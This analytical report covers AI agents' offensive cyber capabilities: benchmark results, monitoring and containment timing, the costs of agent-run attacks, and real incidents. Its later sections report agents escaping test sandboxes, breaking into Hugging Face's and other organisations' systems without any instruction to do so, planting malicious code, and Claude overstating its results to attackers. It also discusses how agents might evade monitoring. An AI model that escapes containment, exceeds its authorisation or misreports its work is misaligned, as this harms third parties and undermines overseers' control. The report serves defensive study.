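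The browser result is stronger evidence about real browsers than the Firefox test, because the final target had its normal protections. The agent spent 12 hours adapting an existing exploit to that target, which gives a rough idea of how much work the previously missing protections added in this one case. But an agent that started with the official release might have needed more or less than 41 hours in total, and a different browser might have stopped it.

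In its own tests of GPT-6 Astra, Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This result is compatible with OpenAI's if the targets or the available computing time differed. OpenAI is withholding the names and detailed configurations of its targets until their makers can fix the flaws, so outsiders cannot compare them with Irregular's.

OpenAI also tested agents on software like that in its internal systems, including programs that run untrusted code and filters on outgoing traffic. GPT-6 Astra broke 10 of the 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. OpenAI says its real systems surround such software with further containers and virtual machines and do not rely on any one piece of it. The test therefore measures well how often an agent can break a single layer, but not how often it could get through all of them.

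### From one program to an organisation

The agents in these tests started with a known vulnerability, except in the searches for new flaws. Criminals often do too, because they can learn from a published patch what was wrong with the old version. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. Without the source code, it also turned 8 of 21 Windows kernel patches into complete exploit chains that took an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine.

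Every flaw in the original ExploitGym and ExploitBench collections already had a fix, so the results apply mainly to computers whose owners have not yet installed those fixes.

An exploit that works in a test may also need much more work before an attacker can use it. Lee and Brumley did not measure whether exploits would still work if the attacker did not know the exact software version, or whether security tools would catch them. They also did not require the agent to keep its access afterwards.

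Cheng and colleagues compare the top level of ExploitBench to taking control of one browser tab. If an employee of the dental wholesaler opened a malicious page, an attacker at that level would still have most of the attack chain to complete. Those steps would take place on the wholesaler's own machines, where somebody might notice them, unlike practice on a private copy of the browser.

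## Can monitoring and response catch an attack run by agents?

The intruders at the dental wholesaler copied a customer database at night while nobody was watching. To stop them, the company would have had to record what its machines were doing, spot the suspicious activity in that record, and cut the intruders off before they finished.

### From a log to a disconnected machine

Computers keep logs, which are records of events such as logins, connections and changes to files. Many organisations send copies to a central system that compares events from different machines and raises an alert if they match a known pattern of attack or look unusual for that network. Endpoint tools monitor which programs run on individual laptops and servers and what those programs access, and they can block some actions immediately.

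An analyst then triages the alerts, deciding which to investigate first and which to dismiss. At the wholesaler, an alert might show that the home-working server has begun sending out a lot of data at two in the morning. That could be a theft or a new backup program. The analyst has to find out which account started the transfer, whether anybody scheduled it, and what else the account did that night. If it is an intrusion, the analyst contains it by disconnecting the server and locking the account. Finding every other machine and account the intruders control takes longer, but they can return through any that are missed. Large organisations have a security operations centre, a team that does this work around the clock. A dental wholesaler might pay an outside firm to do it, or have nobody to do it at all.

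Triage is difficult because nearly everything that happens on a network is harmless. Suppose the wholesaler's systems log a million events a day and an intruder causes 100 of them. A detector that flags 99% of the intruder's events and 0.1% of the harmless ones would raise about 1,100 alerts a day, of which 99 would be real. At five minutes each, an analyst would need about 92 hours to review one day's alerts.

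Security tools help by grouping related alerts, but *Operationalizing Google Agentic Threat Intelligence* (Brubaker and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) still describes security teams as having more data than they can effectively analyse. Brubaker and Kapellmann Zafra were promoting a Google product meant to solve this problem, so they had a reason to stress it.

### How much time the defender has

A defender who relies on monitoring can prevent an attack from succeeding only if

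time to notice + time to investigate + time to contain < time the attacker needs to reach the goal

Agents can reduce the time an attacker needs. ITPro's *‘We can assume that all threat actors are using AI’* describes a 2026 case in which attackers used agents to compromise a cloud resource, then plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details, all in under six hours. In a later campaign, attackers went from one foothold to control of a company's whole Windows domain within minutes, according to the security company GreyNoise, cited in Riley (2026), *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*. Those attackers probably used language models to build their exploits, but it is less clear that an agent also did the work inside the network.

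Defenders' software can record an event and raise an alert in seconds, so most of the delay comes from people. The alert waits in a queue until an analyst reads it and looks for an innocent explanation. Then someone with enough authority, who may be asleep, has to agree to disconnect a server that the business depends on. Defenders have time for these steps when an intrusion lasts for weeks, but may not when it lasts six hours.

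If an attack lasted 15.4 hours, the median length of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs in Zero Energy, and began at 5:30 p.m. as staff went home, it would finish shortly before 9 a.m. A company that didn't read its alerts until 9 would be too late to stop the attack, but a team working overnight would have most of those hours to respond.

AISI's *Incident Report* gives a timeline of a real response, after agents it was testing took unauthorised actions against people and organisations outside the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines.

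But the activity had begun on 25 July. If the response had taken one minute instead of an hour, the agents would still have had up to three days. AISI had general security monitoring but no tool built to watch the evaluation as it ran. It says such a tool could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. The case differs from an intrusion because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so much of their traffic was legitimate. A maintainer of the open-source project caught the malicious code by reading it.

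One of the agents had also left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a US research organisation, also saw one AI model save time and money by using the progress a different model had already made against a target. Defenders who disconnect an intruder but leave its changes in place may therefore make the next attack easier, even if a different attacker carries it out.

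### What the tests leave out

"The Last Ones" had no defenders and no penalty for triggering alerts, which limited what AISI could conclude from it. In April 2026, AISI said that it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. It planned new ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. In July, AISI reported that its ranges still had no active defenders or penalties for triggering alerts.

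Zero Energy later supplied the endpoint protection, but Zorz reports that it did not supply a response to alerts. An alert that would have led an analyst to disconnect the agent's first machine therefore did not result in a disconnection.

AISI's staff needed up to an hour to contain the July incident after an alert. A team that fast could have stopped even the quickest Zero Energy run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, if a convincing alert had arrived within the first four hours. The published result doesn't establish whether the team would have received one.

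Sperisen and colleagues argue that tests should now include active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They add that such tests are much more complex and expensive to build, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. An agent that gets past one team might fail against another, so a fair test would need several teams. Each team would have to be on duty for roughly 185 hours if the test had twelve runs of about 15 hours each, as in Zero Energy. The defenders would also know that an attack was coming, which analysts at a real company usually don't.

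Simulated defenders are easier to use repeatedly. Liu and colleagues included them in some of the networks in AgentCyberRange, but the average scores also cover networks without them, so the averages do not show how much the defenders reduced the agents' success.

### Agents and professionals on a live network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, had ten security professionals and several AI agents look for vulnerabilities in a large research university's computer science networks. These networks had real users and about 8,000 machines in 12 subnetworks. The professionals and agents started with the permissions of a student account. The professionals each received $2,000 and had up to ten hours of active work over four days.

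The researchers built their own agent system, ARTEMIS, in which one model supervises others that work on separate targets at the same time. It ran for 16 hours, but only the first 10 hours counted. Points for each vulnerability depended on how difficult it was to find and exploit and how much harm it could do.

| Participant | Findings submitted | Share valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
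| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS scored higher than nine of the ten professionals. GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent, an older agent system, so the software around a model made a large difference. Three other agent systems found nothing. Two refused the task, and one stalled early.

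The university had more protection than most test ranges. It scanned for vulnerabilities every month, enforced strict patching and required firewalls on individual machines. It also required intrusion detection, endpoint tools and central logging on its riskier systems. But the IT staff knew about the test and manually approved flagged actions that they would normally have stopped.

The scores therefore measure how well people and agents find flaws in a real network when its defenders let them continue. Setting off an alarm did not lower a score. Under normal conditions, the staff might have removed both ARTEMIS and the best professional from the network in the first hour.

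Defenders would probably have noticed some of ARTEMIS's behaviour. It started another agent whenever a scan found something interesting, and ran as many as eight at once. It also reported successful logins when the site had only sent it back to the login page, a mistake people rarely made, and monitoring tools commonly look for failed logins. But both versions of ARTEMIS also broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers wouldn't load its page. An organisation may not be monitoring its oldest equipment if it assumes nobody will bother to attack it.

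Lin and colleagues had too few participants for meaningful statistical tests, and the models in ARTEMIS are now well behind the best ones. Repeating the study with current models would probably produce higher scores, but would show little about detection unless the IT staff responded as usual.

### How much noise agents make

The best evidence that defenders can notice agents comes from real attacks. Attackers gain speed by letting agent tools run without restriction. But according to Riley, Google's threat intelligence group reported in November 2026 that tools run this way leave a noisy trail, which makes them easier to detect for now.

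Triage is easier when an intruder generates more suspicious activity. If the wholesaler's intruder caused 1,000 events a day instead of 100, the same detector would raise about 2,000 alerts, and half of them would be real instead of one in eleven. An analyst who opened three alerts at random would have an 87% chance of finding a real one, up from about 25%.

However, Google can describe only the attacks that somebody noticed. Any agents that work quietly are less likely to appear in its evidence, so the report can't establish how noisy agents are on average. The noise also depends partly on how people run these tools, and they may run them differently once the noise starts getting them caught.

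A test by Irregular avoids this selection problem because the testers know about every attempt. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, average success rose from 85% to 100% on challenges in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks, but only from 51% to 52% on evasion. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once. The two it never solved were evasion challenges, since it had perfect scores in the other categories. The results suggest that a model can become much better at breaking in without becoming better at staying hidden. But 22 challenges is a small set, and an agent that succeeds at evasion about half the time is already a problem for defenders.

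NCSC's experience also gives defenders some reason for confidence. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency added that none of the weaknesses were new and that the agents' tools gave attackers no new capability. Monitoring systems that recognise those tools when a person uses them should often recognise them when an agent does. They would be less useful against the agents in Zero Energy, which built or repaired their own tools. Against these agents, defenders would have to rely more on recognising suspicious behaviour, such as an account reading records it has never needed before.

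Even a noisy attack can succeed if the people who should respond are busy. The campaign that GreyNoise tracked hit hundreds of organisations, beginning four days after the flaws became public. Suppose an outside firm monitors 300 companies and its analysts can handle three intrusions at a time. If 30 clients raise genuine alarms in the same afternoon, 27 must wait, however obvious the alerts are. Companies also have less time to patch. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that the time between a vulnerability's disclosure and its active exploitation shrank from weeks to days in the second half of 2025. Companies that cannot patch within days have to depend more on monitoring.

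### Decoys

A decoy is a machine, account or file that looks real but has no business use. Employees have no reason to touch it, so almost any contact is suspicious, and analysts do not have to pick the alert out of many false alarms.

If the wholesaler adds five decoys to a network of 20 real machines, an intruder who cannot tell them apart and examines five machines at random has a 71% chance of touching at least one decoy. An intruder who examines ten has a 94% chance. An agent can search widely in little time, but each extra machine it examines here adds to its risk of exposure. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested spent many of their steps on machines with no usable weakness, so decoys would probably have exposed them often.

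Decoys affect human attackers. In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) had more than 130 professional testers attack a network over two days. Decoys hindered them, most of all when the researchers had also told them that the network might contain deception. A company may therefore gain something by announcing that it uses decoys, but agents may not react to the announcement as people did.

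*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes a fake server put on the public internet to look for AI agents. The researchers checked its visitors for signs that a language model was choosing the actions. In about three months, they recorded some eight million attempts and identified eight that might have come from AI agents. They could not confirm what those eight visitors were, and the count is too old to indicate how common such agents are now. A server on the open internet also attracts different visitors from a decoy deep inside a company, where very few contacts would be innocent.

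### Automatic containment

If people respond too slowly, software could disconnect machines automatically. NCSC expects AI agents to detect and contain breaches at machine speed in future, according to Futurescot. But NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* says that defenders cannot use AI in the same way that attackers can. One difference is that an attacker whose agent crashes a victim's server may lose only that attempt, while a company whose agent wrongly shuts down its own servers cannot do business.

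Suppose wrongly disconnecting the wholesaler's order system would cost $20,000 in lost sales, and letting a real intruder continue would cost $100,000. Disconnecting it is worthwhile only if the chance that the alert is real exceeds 20,000 ÷ (20,000 + 100,000), or about one in six. In the earlier example, only one alert in eleven was real, so software that acted on every alert would do more harm than good. If nine out of ten alerts from decoys are real, acting on those immediately makes sense. Disconnecting a single laptop costs much less than disconnecting the order system, so the software could act on weaker evidence for laptops and leave doubtful cases on the order system to a person.

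## What does an attack cost when agents do the work?

An attack on the dental wholesaler takes more than the criminals' hours at the keyboard. They pay for computing, put effort into attempts that fail, and spend time checking whether an apparent success is real. They need infrastructure, such as servers to work from and a way to collect the ransom. If they use agents, they also need access to a capable model. If somebody catches them, they can lose their tools and their access to the wholesaler's systems, and sometimes they go to prison.

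Agents affect these costs very unevenly.

| Part of the cost | Effect of agents | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled labour | Large reduction | Choosing a target and directing the work |
| Computing | A new cost, usually small per attempt | Long searches that need many attempts |
| Failed attempts | Each failure costs much less | More failures on harder targets |
| Checking results | Cheap if a test gives a clear answer | Findings that need an expert's judgement |
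| Infrastructure | Little change | Servers, accounts and ways to move money |
| Access to a capable model | A new cost | Restrictions on the best models |
| Loss when caught | Little change | Lost access, exposed tools, arrest |

Suppose an attack costs $100,000, of which $80,000 pays for skilled people. If agents did those people's work for 1% of the price, the attack would still cost $20,800, about a fifth of the original cost. Even free agents would save only another $800.

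Agents do make labour cheaper, though. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run in Zero Energy cost $168, or about $11 an hour over 15.4 hours. Lin and colleagues paid the professionals in their university test $2,000 for up to ten hours of work, or at least $200 an hour. An agent and a person do different amounts of work in an hour, but at $200 an hour, even an expert who could finish Zero Energy in one hour would have cost more than the agent.

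Computing is not always cheap. The attack on HAWK's mathematics used about $100,000 of it.

### Finding the expensive stage

An AI model that excels at a stage of an attack that was already cheap does little to reduce the attack's total cost. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) therefore proposed testing models on the stages that cost attackers most. They argued that the main danger was a collapse in the cost of these stages.

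The researchers compared their method to the way economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of typical goods. Their basket contains seven kinds of attack, ranging from phishing to zero-day attacks, and draws on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. To find each kind's bottlenecks, the stages that demand the most time, effort or knowledge, they used records of real breaches and asked experts to estimate relative costs. The next step is to test whether a model lowers the cost of a bottleneck, by measuring how long the work takes, how often it succeeds, how much expertise it still requires and how easily the model can repeat it on other targets. The results are then combined into a single score for the model's effect on costs.

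The framework helps testers decide what to test, but it does not produce a price in dollars. Rodriguez and colleagues describe cost estimates for each stage as "subjective and context-dependent", and their experiment mainly measured success rates.

The model they tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 11 of 50 challenges. It solved 40% of the operational security challenges, which include avoiding detection, but only 6.25% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. In Irregular's 2026 tests, GPT-6 Astra showed the opposite pattern, with perfect scores on exploitation and 52% on evasion. The two sets of challenges differ, so the scores cannot measure the change precisely. But they suggest that the main bottleneck in many attacks is no longer building an exploit and may now be avoiding detection.

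### Cost per success

An attacker pays for failures as well as successes. If attempts are independent, go unnoticed and all have the same chance of success, then

expected cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

An attacker with a 30% success rate needs 3.3 attempts on average to succeed once, and has about an 8% chance of failing seven times in a row.

AISI put the price of a 100-million-token attempt on its ranges at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. That model never finished "The Last Ones" in ten attempts, so about $850 of computing produced no complete attack. A model that succeeded 26% of the time would still fail ten times in a row about one time in twenty. At that success rate, each complete attack would cost about $330. The actual cost per success was probably higher, but the test puts no upper limit on it.

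Claude Mythos Preview finished the same range in 3 of 10 attempts when AISI first tested it. AISI did not publish a price for those attempts. At $85 per attempt, each success would have cost about $280, and at five times that price, about $1,400. AISI says a human expert would need about 20 hours, which would cost $4,000 at the rate Lin and colleagues paid.

These estimates are rough because three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%. At $85 an attempt, each success would cost between $130 and $1,300. The agent still costs less than the expert, but only on a network where nobody interferes.

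*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports a later AISI figure of about $42 for each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on a small corporate network called Doing Life. If the $42 covers only the successful run, and failed runs cost the same, the cost per success is $140. On a harder version of the network, the model succeeded once. If that also took ten attempts, the cost per success rises to $420, though the difference between three successes and one could easily be luck.

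A low price per attempt can be misleading if the model rarely succeeds. AISI estimated that a range attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an older open-weight model, cost $1.19. But DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far through "The Last Ones" as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the strongest models even when it came out. If DeepSeek V4-Pro finished once in a thousand attempts, each success would cost $1,190.

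All 12 GPT-6.2 Astra runs in Zero Energy succeeded, so dividing by the success rate makes no difference. The $168 is a median (GPT-6 Astra's was $429), but the formula needs the average, which a few long runs could push higher. The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run cost about $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be.

### What it costs to search for a flaw

Carlini and colleagues give an even clearer example of a price that makes sense only in hindsight. They used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The most serious flaw it found was 27 years old and would let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The run that found it cost under $50.

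The run that found the flaw cost $50, but it was one of a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000. The researchers note that $50 understates the cost of finding the flaw, because they could not tell in advance which run would succeed.

But charging the whole $20,000 to one flaw overstates its cost, because the search also produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40 in total, they cost about $500 each. This average is useful to someone who wants to fix them all, but less useful to a criminal who needs one particular kind of flaw. The gang that wants the wholesaler's customer records, for example, gains little from a flaw that only lets it crash a server.

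The cost of finding a comparable flaw in another program is also very uncertain. With one success in a thousand runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about forty times lower to nearly six times higher. At $20 a run, finding one could therefore cost from about $3,600 to nearly $800,000, even if the next program were just as hard to search.

A second search, of the video software FFmpeg, cost roughly $10,000 for several hundred runs. It found several important vulnerabilities, including one 16 years old. Carlini and colleagues thought this flaw would be difficult to turn into a working exploit. An attacker would therefore also have had to pay to develop an exploit, and might not have succeeded.

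### Who pays for checking

Memory flaws are easy to confirm because a standard testing tool detects the error when it occurs. When an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, reported 112 such flaws in Firefox, all of them were real. An error in the rules for who may approve a refund is harder to check, because someone has to know what the rules should have been.

Judging how serious a flaw is takes more work. Carlini and colleagues had professional reviewers examine 198 of Mythos Preview's reports. The reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. This is good evidence that the ratings are useful for deciding what to look at first. The researchers still paid people to validate reports before sending them to the software's maintainers.

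A defender has to understand each finding, decide whether it matters and arrange a fix. In April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Attackers can skip most of this work because they need only one usable flaw and can test an exploit on their own copy of the software.

### The same sums for a defender's audit

OpenBSD's developers could have run the same thousand searches for the same $20,000. If the searches produced 40 findings and each took an expert four hours to check at $200 an hour, checking would cost another $32,000. The audit would then cost $52,000 before any fixes, and most of that would pay for the experts' time.

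In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026), Willison relays Drew Breunig's observation that AISI's results improved as it spent more on tokens. If models keep finding exploits for as long as someone keeps paying, Breunig argued, defenders must "spend more tokens discovering exploits than attackers will spend exploiting them".

A simple model supports part of this. Suppose a program has one serious flaw, and each $20 search has an independent 0.1% chance of finding it. A defender who pays for 1,000 searches has a 63% chance of finding the flaw. If an attacker later pays for the same number, there is a 23% chance that the defender missed the flaw and the attacker finds it. If the defender instead pays $60,000 for 3,000 searches, that chance falls to 3%.

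But the searches may not be independent. If the defender's model cannot recognise a certain kind of flaw, running more searches with it won't help, and an attacker with a better model may find the flaw quickly. AISI's results also came from a network with a planted route to the goal, so they are weak evidence that more spending will keep turning up new flaws in well-examined software. Defenders can also spend money on preventing flaws instead of searching for them. For example, a parameterised query rules out SQL injection in a form without anyone having to search for it.

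### Novices, technical users and agents

Two RAND studies measured how much skill an attacker still needs. The first, which AISI commissioned, tested people who had chatbots to help them. The second gave the same challenges to agents.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 participants, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Only half could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The participants were novices and more technical users, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. The trial had no separate group of established experts. Its three attack chains covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

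In a trial of 157 people, AI made little measurable difference to whether participants completed a whole attack. On the easiest attack chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical users, but most of the trial's estimates were not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Dividing the participants by skill and by access to AI left small groups, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

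Novices who finished did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical users 1.4 times faster. These figures leave out everyone who failed, and those who finished with AI may differ from those who finished without it. Novices benefited most on the first questions, where AI seemed to help them get started. Refusals made the models less useful, and half of the participants with AI met at least one.

Sperisen and colleagues then ran agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on the same challenges. The agents solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given up to eight hours. The agents' instructions contained no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

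The agents used newer models than the people had, so we cannot tell how much of this striking contrast came from better models and how much from letting them act on their own. One agent also built on another model's progress, so $20 may be slightly too low. The challenges had no active defenders. The comparison also had no expert group, so it does not show whether agents were cheaper or better than skilled attackers.

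It is still strong evidence that a novice no longer needs much skill to attack a vulnerable, unwatched system. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that unskilled people will be able to exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked a stronger model, Mythos Preview, to find a serious vulnerability overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. These engineers were not typical novices, since they worked at an AI company and had access to a model that most people did not.

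### How soon low prices spread

The companies behind closed models can monitor customers, block requests and withdraw access. These controls add to an attacker's costs, although no published price includes those costs. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor every user or recall the copies.

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cyber ability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month and 7-month figures come from different tests. On separate cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the longer cyber ranges, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI considers the cyber range results weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also made no special effort to get the best performance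 from the open-weight models, so the real gap may be slightly smaller.

The estimate did not settle whether open-weight models would match the big jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. Later in July, CAISI and AISI found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest closed models. In December, AISI reported that Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5, a model from June. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, had released K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held.

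On Doing Life, Mythos 5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Kimi K3.1 Pro in three, a difference far too small to rank them. Barry estimates a similar gap in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks.

If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, one will match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, between January and April 2027. This fits NCSC's assessment, reported by Martin, that open-weight models will probably gain the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027. The gap could widen or close, and AISI does not claim to know which.

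The open-weight models may also be cheaper to use. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. These figures use advertised prices, and running a model through another provider or on one's own machines could cost more or less.

### Cheap attempts against well-defended targets

If defenders may catch an attacker and each detection costs the attacker something, the formula needs another term:

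expected cost per success = (cost per attempt + chance of detection × loss per detection) ÷ success rate

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in Zero Energy cost $168. Suppose a team of defenders now catches 80% of attempts before they reach the goal, and the other 20% succeed. If each detection costs the attacker $10,000 in lost access and exposed tools, the expected cost of a success is about $40,800. Only $840 of that is for computing, so making the agent free would barely help the attacker. If the first detection also lets the defenders shut the attacker out for good, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is 20%, whatever an attempt costs.

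The loss varies a great deal between attackers. A spy who used a rare zero-day may be unable to use it anywhere once the software's maker learns of it, while a criminal who used a public exploit loses little and can move on to another company. Agents may reduce the loss by making it easier to replace exposed tools or find another flaw, but they don't reduce the risk of arrest.

Strong protections can also keep the success rate at zero, in which case cheaper attempts don't help the attacker. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs were substantially cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol's at the same assumed price per token. But GPT-6 Astra still failed at most of the medium and hard challenges, so the savings applied only to targets it could break.

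Zero Energy is the best evidence that cheap attempts can mean cheap attacks on strong protections. The typical successful attack there cost a few hundred dollars at most. But nobody responded to the agents, so the result supports the claim only for well-protected networks that nobody monitors. No published test reports both the price of an attempt and the chance that a competent team would stop it.

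Low costs matter most for targets that were once too small to be worth an expert's time. In the earlier example, an exploit for a program with 10,000 users cost $50,000 and could earn only $10,000. If agents cut the cost to $5,000, the same attack would make a $5,000 profit. The dental wholesaler had an unpatched server and nobody watching at night, so its attackers would have paid little more than the cost of computing and infrastructure.

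## What has happened in real attacks so far?

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using its Claude models to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic believes it was the first documented case of a large-scale cyberattack that ran mostly without human intervention.

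The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful. People picked the targets. The agents then mapped networks, found vulnerabilities, built exploits, tested stolen logins and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. A person still had to approve the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen logins on further systems, and the final choice of what to take.

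Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. People supplied roughly 4% of the working time in these two examples. Their share of the whole campaign was probably higher because they also chose targets and set up the system.

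The agents made several requests a second at peak times, which is good evidence that no person was typing each instruction. The percentage is less informative because it depends on what counts as work. For example, a two-minute decision to attack a particular government agency may matter more than three hours of scanning.

Claude also made the attackers' job harder by overstating its results. It reported logins that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check everything it claimed. If "a handful" means five, the group got into about one target in six. Anthropic did not name the victims or describe their defences, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were well defended.

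### A zero-day exploit developed with AI

In May 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. Several well-known criminal groups had planned to use it against many victims at once. The flaw was in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems through a web browser. It let an attacker who had a valid username and password skip the second step of a login. Google warned the software's maker and may have stopped the criminals before they used the exploit. There are no known victims.

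Google has high confidence that an AI model helped, because the exploit's code contained long, tutorial-like explanations, a textbook layout and an invented severity score. These are good signs that a model wrote the code but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the exploit. Google believes that AI helped with both. The flaw was a mistaken assumption about whom to trust, which a memory-safe language would not have prevented. Google points out that conventional scanners tend to miss this kind of flaw, while language models are increasingly good at noticing it.

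### An attacker whose agent failed

That same month, a Chinese-speaking attacker gave one instruction to an agent running on DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and apparently left the agent to work alone. It researched known vulnerabilities, chose which ones to use, looked for targets and tried to break in. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, every attempt failed because the targets either required a login or lacked a setting that the exploit needed.

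The attacker did better by hand, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. The agent also exposed the attacker by putting their whole working folder on the open internet, where Unit 42 found it.

Unit 42 correctly concludes that the agent failed by a narrow margin, because it would have gotten into targets with weaker settings. Still, an ordinary login requirement was enough to stop an agent that could choose its own targets and keep trying. Unit 42 also says the agent did hundreds of hours of targeting work in minutes, but the agent sampled about 100 of 25,209 possible targets and examined about 40 of them. At 15 minutes each, a person would have needed ten hours to examine those 40.

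### Intrusions nobody ordered

The most detailed evidence about agents on real networks comes from accidents. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of the company's production systems. The agents had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, and left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face did not know who had sent them or which model they used.

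Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they had been taking ExploitGym, the exploit-building test described earlier, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. They escaped that environment and looked for answers to the test. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some of it. Nobody had told either model to attack Hugging Face.

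According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took complete control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from having access to one part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Some of the vulnerabilities they used were zero-days.

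Hugging Face's systems were defended in most respects. The company monitored them, and an AI model that sorted its alerts helped detect the intrusion. But the agents first ran commands on a Saturday, and the company says it detected the intrusion the following week. It later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

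OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. In late May, one OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to the ExploitGym test, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

The agents' persistence did not improve their scores. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198. Many agents already had the right answer to their task but believed the scoring required more, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days.

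The Hugging Face intrusion is unlikely to have been staged, although Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that some commentators suspected the AI companies of staging such incidents to show off their models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before it knew whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI later found credentials among its agents' files, including two that Hugging Face had already replaced.

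OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models broke into three real organisations in six of the runs. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

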